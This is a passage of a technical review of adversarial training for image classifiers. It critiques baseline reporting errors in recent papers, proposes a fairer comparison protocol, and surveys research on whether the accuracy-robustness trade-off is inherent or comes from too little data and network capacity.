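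### Figures copied from other papers

Copied figures reflect the original training settings, which can greatly affect a method's ranking. For example, the RAAT paper gives two sets of figures for MAIL on CIFAR-100. MAIL ranks second of ten methods by mean score with the figures in the ResNet-18 table (60.74% clean accuracy and 22.44% under AutoAttack), but last of twelve with those in the PreActResNet-18 table (46.50% and 16.70%).

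The two pairs come from different sources. For the ResNet-18 table, Wang and colleagues took figures from the original papers and from the paper that proposed MAIL. The lower pair matches the results of Kanai and colleagues, who trained MAIL as a baseline for their own method, SOVR. Wang and Liu copied those results into the RPAT paper, and Wang and colleagues list the same numbers in the RAAT paper. MAIL's rank depends on who trained it, which readers can see only by comparing the tables.

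Other rows have the wrong network name. The CIFAR-100 figures for MMA and SOVR are identical in the ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18 tables. Kanai and colleagues obtained them with PreActResNet-18, so the ResNet-18 entries are mislabelled. The DUCAT paper makes the same mistake on CIFAR-10, where a note says that ReBAT is the only listed method that uses PreActResNet-18. It also credits MMA's AutoAttack result to the original MMA paper, which first appeared in 2018, before AutoAttack existed. The two networks are similar in size, so the wrong labels probably do little harm, but they show that copied figures get little checking.

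In a third example, the RPAT and RAAT papers list ReBAT at 82.09% clean accuracy and 50.72% under AutoAttack, while the DUCAT paper lists 78.71% and 51.49%. The DUCAT paper's figures are probably for ReBAT++, a variant that trains with a stronger attack and has about three points less clean accuracy. They make ReBAT appear to lose far more clean accuracy than it does.

The entry for RPAT itself is harder to explain. In the PreActResNet-18 comparison on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues list it at 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% under AutoAttack, lower than the 82.63% and 51.00% that Wang and Liu published for RPAT++. They say that each entry is the best result among the original papers, the RPAT paper and their own reruns, so they should have used the higher pair. With the published figures, RAAT#'s lead over RPAT++ shrinks from 0.49 to 0.13 points in clean accuracy and from 0.90 to 0.65 under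 AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the clean lead shrinks from 0.49 to 0.08. RAAT# still has the higher robust accuracy, but the clean accuracies are practically equal.

### The strength of the reproduced baselines

The TRADES model that the three papers share has 79.67% clean accuracy and 47.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. In the AR-AT paper, Waseda and colleagues, who also used ResNet-18, obtained 81.25% and about 48.5% for TRADES, which are 1.6 and 0.9 points higher. Compared with their TRADES model, RAAT would be 2.4 points higher in clean accuracy but about half a point lower under AutoAttack, whereas the RAAT paper reports a small gain under AutoAttack over the shared model.

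Comparing TRADES with PGD-AT also suggests that the RAAT paper's TRADES baseline is somewhat weak. When Pang and colleagues trained both on WideResNet-34-10 with the same recipe, TRADES lost 1.6 to 2.0 points of clean accuracy relative to PGD-AT and gained about as much under AutoAttack. In the RAAT paper, TRADES loses 3.3 points on ResNet-18 and gains only 0.9. The different network may explain part of this, but on WideResNet-28-10 TRADES still loses 2.1 points and gains only 0.9.

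TRADES is also run at a single setting, $\beta = 6$, which suits robustness. Wang and colleagues went further than most by varying the penalty weight for TRADES, MART, Consistency-AT and RAAT. Judging by robustness alone, they found the best values were around 6 to 8 for TRADES and MART and between 1 and 3 for the other two. A method meant to recover clean accuracy is better compared with TRADES at a lower $\beta$. The original sweep on ResNet-18 suggests that $\beta = 2$ would raise TRADES's clean accuracy by several points.

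The PGD-AT baseline looks sound by comparison, since it is much more robust than the one in the AR-AT paper. Each paper therefore has a strong version of one baseline and a weak version of the other, so it is fairer to compare each new method with the stronger version of each baseline, whichever paper it comes from.

### The cost of two augmentations

PGD-AT with ten attack steps needs 11 forward-backward passes per image. RPAT needs only about 13, because it uses the same attack and also runs the clean image and the midpoint through the network.

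Consistency-AT attacks two augmentations of every image, so the attack alone takes 20 passes. RAAT does the same and also runs the small attack that identifies boundary samples. Wang and colleagues do not say how many steps the small attack takes. If it takes ten, RAAT needs at least 30 passes for its attacks, or 40 if it checks both augmentations, which is three to four times as many as PGD-AT. Wang and colleagues give no training times for RAAT, although they name efficiency as a concern for future work in their conclusion.

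A method can reasonably use more computation than PGD-AT, but this makes the comparison between them harder to interpret. Over 110 epochs, PGD-AT trains on 110 attacked versions of each image, while a method that uses two augmentations trains on 220. Some of the gain could come from the extra versions rather than from the penalty, much as AutoAugment accounted for most of the robustness gain of Consistency-AT. A simple control would be PGD-AT on two attacked augmentations of each image with no penalty between them. Giving PGD-AT more epochs is a worse control because it causes robust overfitting unless training also includes something like weight averaging.

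The DUCAT paper reports that its dummy classes add between 0.32 and 1.15 minutes of training time per epoch on an RTX 4090 graphics card, depending on the base method.

### Percentages that do not match the table

In the RAAT paper's summary rows, seven of the 30 percentage improvements are wrong, all of them for WideResNet-28-10. They differ by more than 0.1 from the values recalculated from the accuracies in the same table, which is too much for rounding to explain.

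| Dataset | Measure | Printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-100 | +0.37% | +0.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | −1.40% | −1.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | +2.56% | +1.97% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | −1.41% | −3.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD-10 | +1.13% | +1.26% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | +2.75% | +2.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack | +5.09% | +4.98% |

Four of the errors make RAAT look better than it is and three make it look worse, so they seem accidental, perhaps left over from an earlier version of the results. The only important error is in clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, where the printed loss would be correct if RAAT had reached 50.42% instead of 49.32%.

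Wang and colleagues claim more in their text than their table supports, even if its percentages are taken as printed. They write that their methods perform best on both networks, in clean accuracy and against the different attacks. In the table, Consistency-AT has the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the wide network, TRADES has the highest on Tiny-ImageNet with the same network, and MART does best under PGD-10 on Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18. Wang and Liu are more careful in the RPAT paper, where they underline every score that their penalty failed to improve.

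The DUCAT paper mistakenly understates one of its gains. The average gain in clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet with the wide network should be 17.1%, but the table gives 14.9%, which is the figure for ResNet-18.

### AR-AT, DUCAT and CA-AT on the same points

AR-AT has the largest lead over its baselines. The PGD-AT baseline in its own paper is weak, but AR-AT still beats the stronger PGD-AT runs in the RAAT paper by many times the usual variation between runs. Waseda and colleagues also traced a curve for one baseline, TRADES-AWP, which neither the RAAT nor the RPAT paper does. The main unfairness is that they did not use weight averaging for that baseline, although AR-AT's best result uses it.

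DUCAT has the same baselines as RAAT, and its margins are too large to be noise. But its comparisons have two problems that matter far more than noise or borrowed figures. The AutoAttack figures do not measure DUCAT's robustness properly, and the comparison of clean accuracy is uneven because DUCAT adds a labelled loss on clean images that three of its four base methods lack.

The baseline for CA-AT is doubtful. Xue and colleagues compare CA-AT with training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss, which reached 82.39% clean accuracy and 47.03% under PGD on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Because this baseline trains partly on clean images, it should have higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT, which trains only on adversarial ones. Yet the PGD-AT runs in the RAAT paper did better on both measures, with 82.92% clean accuracy and 51.81% under PGD-10. A better training recipe would probably raise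 the mixed baseline's clean accuracy well above 82.39%, which would shrink CA-AT's 4.2-point gain.

### A protocol that would settle such claims

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies fast adversarial training, which replaces the many steps of PGD with a single one. It keeps its own method's settings the same for all datasets and networks, and runs rival methods with the best configuration that earlier papers reported. This stops researchers from tuning only their own method to each test. Retuning the rivals would be fairer still, because the best configuration under one training recipe may not be the best under another.

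For a claim to recover clean accuracy, a fair comparison could work like this:

1. Choose the rivals before training. For RAAT, they would include PGD-AT with weight averaging, TRADES, Consistency-AT with and without RPAT, and AR-AT. Add PGD-AT on two attacked augmentations as a control.
2. Train every model in one code base with one strong recipe, and copy no figures from other papers.
3. Set aside part of the training images for validation. Use them to choose settings and checkpoints by the same rule for every method, and touch the test images only once.
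4. Give each method the same number of trials to tune. Vary the setting that controls its balance, such as $\beta$ in TRADES or the training budget in PGD-AT, and compare clean accuracy at equal AutoAttack accuracy.
5. Report forward-backward passes and training time for each method, and include a comparison in which the baseline may spend the same computing time.
6. Decide in advance on the smallest gain worth claiming, and train enough models to detect it. Publish every run and the trained weights.

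Methods that change how outputs become predictions would need an adapted attack as well as AutoAttack.

Smaller gains take many more runs to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs, about six runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of half a point. For a difference of 0.25 points, roughly RAAT's lead over Consistency-AT on ResNet-18, the same chance requires about 17 runs per method.

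Running one setting of one method 17 times is feasible on small networks. The timings in the DUCAT paper imply an average of about four and a half minutes per epoch for the four base methods. At that speed, a run of 110 epochs takes a little over eight hours, and 17 runs take about 140 hours on one graphics card. The RAAT paper lists eight such cards, which could finish the 17 runs in about 25 hours if each run needs only one card. Tracing full curves with 17 runs at every setting would take far longer, so it would make sense to use two or three runs per setting and save the extra runs for settings where two methods come close.

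## Is the trade-off inherent, or a shortage of data and capacity?

A fair comparison can show which method recovers the most clean accuracy, but not how much of the lost accuracy is recoverable. If accuracy and robustness conflict in the data, no loss function or training recipe can recover all of it. If the drop comes from too few training images or too small a network, more data or a larger network may help more than another penalty term in the loss.

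### A problem with a built-in conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and $d + 1$ features. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, and is only weakly correlated with the label.

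With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.04$ and $p = 0.95$, a classifier that uses a single weak feature is right about 52% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.08. This hardly affects the first feature, which is always +1 or −1. But if the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.08 against the label, their average moves from 0.04 to −0.04, and a classifier that relies on that average is almost always wrong.

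Other classifiers have the same problem. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the first feature points to the wrong class and the weak features to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must usually side with the weak features. After the attack, the other 95% of inputs show the same pattern, with the first feature pointing to one class and the weak features to the other. The classifier sides with the weak features again, and this time it is wrong. Its robust accuracy can be at most 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

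$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Robust accuracy can be at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and at most 95% when clean accuracy is 95%. A classifier reaches the second limit by using only the first feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier leads to exactly this solution, which loses almost five points of clean accuracy that more training data cannot recover.

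### Useful features that an attacker can change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for similar features in real images. They built a training set in which only fragile features could teach the right classes:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, and pick a target class at random, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until a normally trained network calls it a cat.
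3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
4. Train a new network on these images in the normal way, and test it on the original test images.

The new network classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Random guessing would give 10%. Some of this accuracy could come from robust features, because the perturbation may slightly change those too. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class by a fixed rule, such as cat for every dog. The visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, but accuracy on the test images was still 43.7%.

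Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found more direct evidence by splitting CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. A normal network still reached about 85% test accuracy after they removed the first 512 of the 3,072 components, which left only about 2% of the variation. With only the first 16 components, which hold about 72% of the variation, a network fitted over 99% of the training images but classified only 43% of the test images correctly. The directions in which images vary most are hard for an attacker to overwhelm, but they have limited use in classifying new images.

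Both experiments show that normal networks can benefit from features that robust networks have to give up, but not that robust features could never be as accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which normal training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust.

### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

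| Dataset | Twice the perturbation budget | Between training images | Between test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if they are at most twice the attack budget apart. For CIFAR-10, that limit is 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and the closest training images from different classes are about 54 steps apart.

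If whole classes are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. An attacked image is at most 8 steps from its own class and at least 46 from any other, so the attack does not change the prediction. Yang and colleagues conclude that because the classes overlap in the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues, it does not describe real images.

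But distances within a sample are weak evidence about whole classes. If someone drew 50,000 examples from that distribution with the settings above, the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, or 25 times twice the budget, because any two examples differ greatly in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features. The measurement would suggest that the classes are well separated, although no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues' measurements show that the existing test images allow an accurate and robust classifier, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

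Small perturbations rarely mislead people, which is another reason to think such a classifier exists. This argument is weaker for the strongest attacks at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people AutoAttack images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy under AutoAttack levels off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. So there may be a real conflict between accuracy and robustness on a minority of images, even if the classes are far apart in pixel values.

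### Why existence does not make a classifier learnable

The nearest-class rule requires every possible image of each class, but a trainer has only a sample. Prach and Lampert prove that this difference can be very large. In their example, all features but the last are +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from them. The last feature also reveals the label, but it is so small that an attacker can set it to zero.

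For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. A normal classifier that uses the small feature is always right, and so is a robust classifier that applies the complete rule. But the training examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and because the rule is arbitrary, they give no information about the rest. Any learning algorithm therefore has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over all possible rules.

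Real images are more regular than an arbitrary rule, so the theorem shows only that robust learning can be this hard. A milder form of the problem does appear in practice. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with PGD-AT correctly classified 99.84% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.51% of the clean test images. A normally trained network scored 100% on the training images and 93.81% on the test images. Both networks fitted the clean training images, so the ten-point gap on test images is a difference in generalisation.

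Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, reduced this generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of PGD-AT by 1.7 points but lowered its accuracy under the PGD-10 attack by 0.4. For TRADES with $\beta = 3$, clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points and PGD-10 accuracy by 2.4. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose by 1.4 points for PGD-AT and 2.3 for the same TRADES setting, with larger gains in robustness. These results suggest that poor generalisation causes part of the loss of clean accuracy, although PGD-10 is a weak test of robustness.

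### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that robustness requires more data than accuracy in a less artificial problem, the two-class data model that the RAAT paper borrows for its argument about consistency penalties. In this model, one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, but a robust classifier needs a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. No learning algorithm can reduce that number by more than a factor of about $\log d$.

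A rough calculation explains the difference. The class centres are $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has $d$ entries of typical size 1, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. The simplest classifier uses its one example as an estimate of $\theta$, so each of its $d$ weights is off by about $\sigma$. On clean inputs, most of these errors cancel because the noise in a new input is unrelated to them. An attacker can choose the perturbation so that the errors add up to about $\epsilon\sigma d$. The right class normally leads by about $d$, so the attack succeeds once $\epsilon\sigma$ exceeds one. Averaging $n$ examples reduces each weight's error to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attack then fails if $n$ exceeds about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

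The gap depends on the data. In a second problem, every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds the features to these values removes any small perturbation, so it needs no more examples than a normal classifier. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

Their theory helps to explain low robust accuracy, but it does not explain why adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy.

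### Losing clean accuracy without a conflict

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how the trade-off can arise even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. They study linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input features. When many sets of weights fit the training data, training produces the one with the smallest length.

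Suppose the true weights are (10, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with a target of 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 10, requires the first two weights to add up to 10, so the smallest solution becomes (5, 5, 1). This reduces the error in the first weight from 10 to 5 but increases the error in the second from 0 to 5.

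If the second feature varies much more than the first, this makes predictions worse overall. For example, if the two features are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 100 to 25 + 250 = 275. The extra example corresponds to a perturbed image in adversarial training. Its target is correct, but it still harms the model because the data leave the remaining weights undetermined. With enough examples to determine all the weights, the error disappears.

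This theory predicts that the clean-accuracy gap should close as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it shrank as they trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, but fell behind normal training as the data grew. Both patterns may hold over different ranges of training-set size. As Raghunathan and colleagues note, Min and colleagues proved that for weak attacks the gap can first widen and then close, whereas for strong attacks it remains even with infinite data. The CIFAR-10 experiments stop at 50,000 images, so they cannot show which of these happens on that dataset.

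### Self-training on unlabelled images

Robust self-training uses unlabelled images to supply the missing information. The trainer:

1. trains a network normally on the labelled images;
2. uses this network to label a large set of unlabelled images;
3. trains a second network adversarially on both sets, with a clean and a robust loss.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the final model's clean error is no higher than the normal model's and its robust error is equally low. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images.

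| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Normal self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD-AT | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with PGD-AT | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Robust consistency training | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |

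The extra images raise clean accuracy by 1.2 points in normal training, 4.5 points with PGD-AT and 5.7 with TRADES. This is good evidence that a shortage of data hurts adversarial training more than normal training. The gap in clean accuracy between adversarially and normally trained networks, with both using the same images, falls by about two fifths, from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD-AT and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES.

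The 12.7-point gain in the robustness of PGD-AT is less convincing, because the baseline figures appear to come from the original PGD-AT model, which did not use early stopping. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model had 57.7% accuracy under PGD-20, almost as high as the self-trained model's, but only about 86% clean accuracy. Compared with that model, the extra data mainly improve clean accuracy.

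### Generated images and larger networks

Researchers can also create extra training data with diffusion models, which learn to generate new images in the style of CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$. They then fitted a formula for the test loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

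Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other quantities are constants to be estimated. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. A larger network shrinks only the first term and more images shrink only the second, so increasing just one of them soon stops helping. In one fit for high-quality images, the best use of ten times as much computation is a network about 3.6 times larger and a dataset about 2.7 times larger.

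"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 after training on 300 million generated images. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time had about 71%, and WideResNets trained only on the original images had about 50%. However, the paper's scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data. The 74% model took a little over $10^{21}$, about a billion times fewer. More data and larger networks clearly help, but on CIFAR-10 they are an impractical way to remove the remaining error.

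### Gains from data compared with gains from losses

The table compares the self-training results with the improvements that new losses achieved on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The three new methods use ResNet-18, and all are compared with the PGD-AT model in the RAAT paper.

| Change | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 unlabelled images with PGD-AT | +4.5 | +12.7 | PGD |
| 500,000 unlabelled images with TRADES | +5.7 | +7.7 | PGD |
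| AR-AT | +4.9 | +2.3 | AutoAttack |
| RAAT | +0.8 | +1.2 | AutoAttack |
| PGD-AT with RPAT | +0.3 | +1.3 | AutoAttack |

RAAT and RPAT recover far less clean accuracy than the extra images do. AR-AT recovers about as much, but it uses a different network and training recipe, so the comparison is only approximate. Some of the gain from the extra images may also come from longer training.

To separate the effect of data from that of computation, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and lengthened training on the smaller ones to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy, which counts only images for which a proof rules out any successful attack, by about five points. More computation on the same data helped much less. The size of the effect may not carry over to adversarial training, because the study used this certified measure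 and networks that limit how fast their outputs can change.

Bartoldson and colleagues used as much training computation as the previous best method but divided it differently between network size and data. Their network was a third of the size and gained about one point of accuracy under AutoAttack. RAAT's robustness gain over PGD-AT is similar, but PGD-AT is a much weaker baseline.

The choice of loss still matters when there is more data. With self-training, TRADES is 2.1 points less accurate than PGD-AT on clean images and 4.6 points more accurate on adversarial ones. Without the extra images, the differences were 3.3 and 9.6 points. Robust consistency training, which uses the unlabelled images only to keep outputs stable, is 6.5 points less accurate on clean images than self-training with TRADES. Extra images therefore recover clean accuracy only if the loss also trains the network to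 classify them.

It is less clear whether newer losses would help at the largest scale, because Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES throughout. In their scaling experiments, they trained the network on almost every image only once, which leaves little room for robust overfitting. Methods that help mainly by preventing this overfitting, such as Temporal Ensembling, should therefore help less. A loss that helps the network make better use of clean and attacked images could still improve results.

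### Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained networks

Starting from a pretrained network is another way to use more data. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B, an image model with 85 million weights that was pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy fell from 96.26% before adversarial training to 85.04% after PGD-AT on all its weights. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 86.10% to 64.14%. These drops of 11 and 22 points are about as large as those for networks trained from scratch.

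The pretrained model was not especially robust either. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.16%, lower than the 46.74% of the much smaller ResNet-18 in the RAAT paper. The training recipes differ, so this does not show that pretraining harms robustness, but a larger pretrained network does not remove the trade-off on its own.

The same study compares three losses and three ways of fine-tuning. One of these ways, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Another, the proposed method SAFT, runs a short trial of adversarial training and then updates only the weights that received the largest gradients, roughly 5% of those in the main layers.

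| Fine-tuning | PGD-AT: clean | PGD-AT: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack | MART: clean | MART: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.04% | 41.16% | 86.24% | 41.38% | 75.91% | 44.73% |
| LoRA | 79.51% | 38.63% | 86.26% | 38.00% | 66.66% | 38.00% |
| SAFT | 82.55% | 41.61% | 87.00% | 41.04% | 70.68% | 40.50% |

With all weights trainable, TRADES improves on PGD-AT by 1.2 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 points in AutoAttack accuracy. The 0.2-point gain is too small to count without a measure of the variation between runs. With LoRA and SAFT, TRADES raises clean accuracy by 6.8 and 4.5 points, respectively, and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by only about 0.6 points. MART lowers clean accuracy by 9 to 13 points and improves robustness only when all weights are trainable.

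TRADES is the only one of the three losses with a cross-entropy term for clean images. That term may matter more when most of the weights are frozen, because the network has less freedom to stay accurate on clean images while it adapts to attacked ones. TRADES dates from 2019 but can still recover several points of clean accuracy in a pretrained network, at least on small images and with a model of this size.
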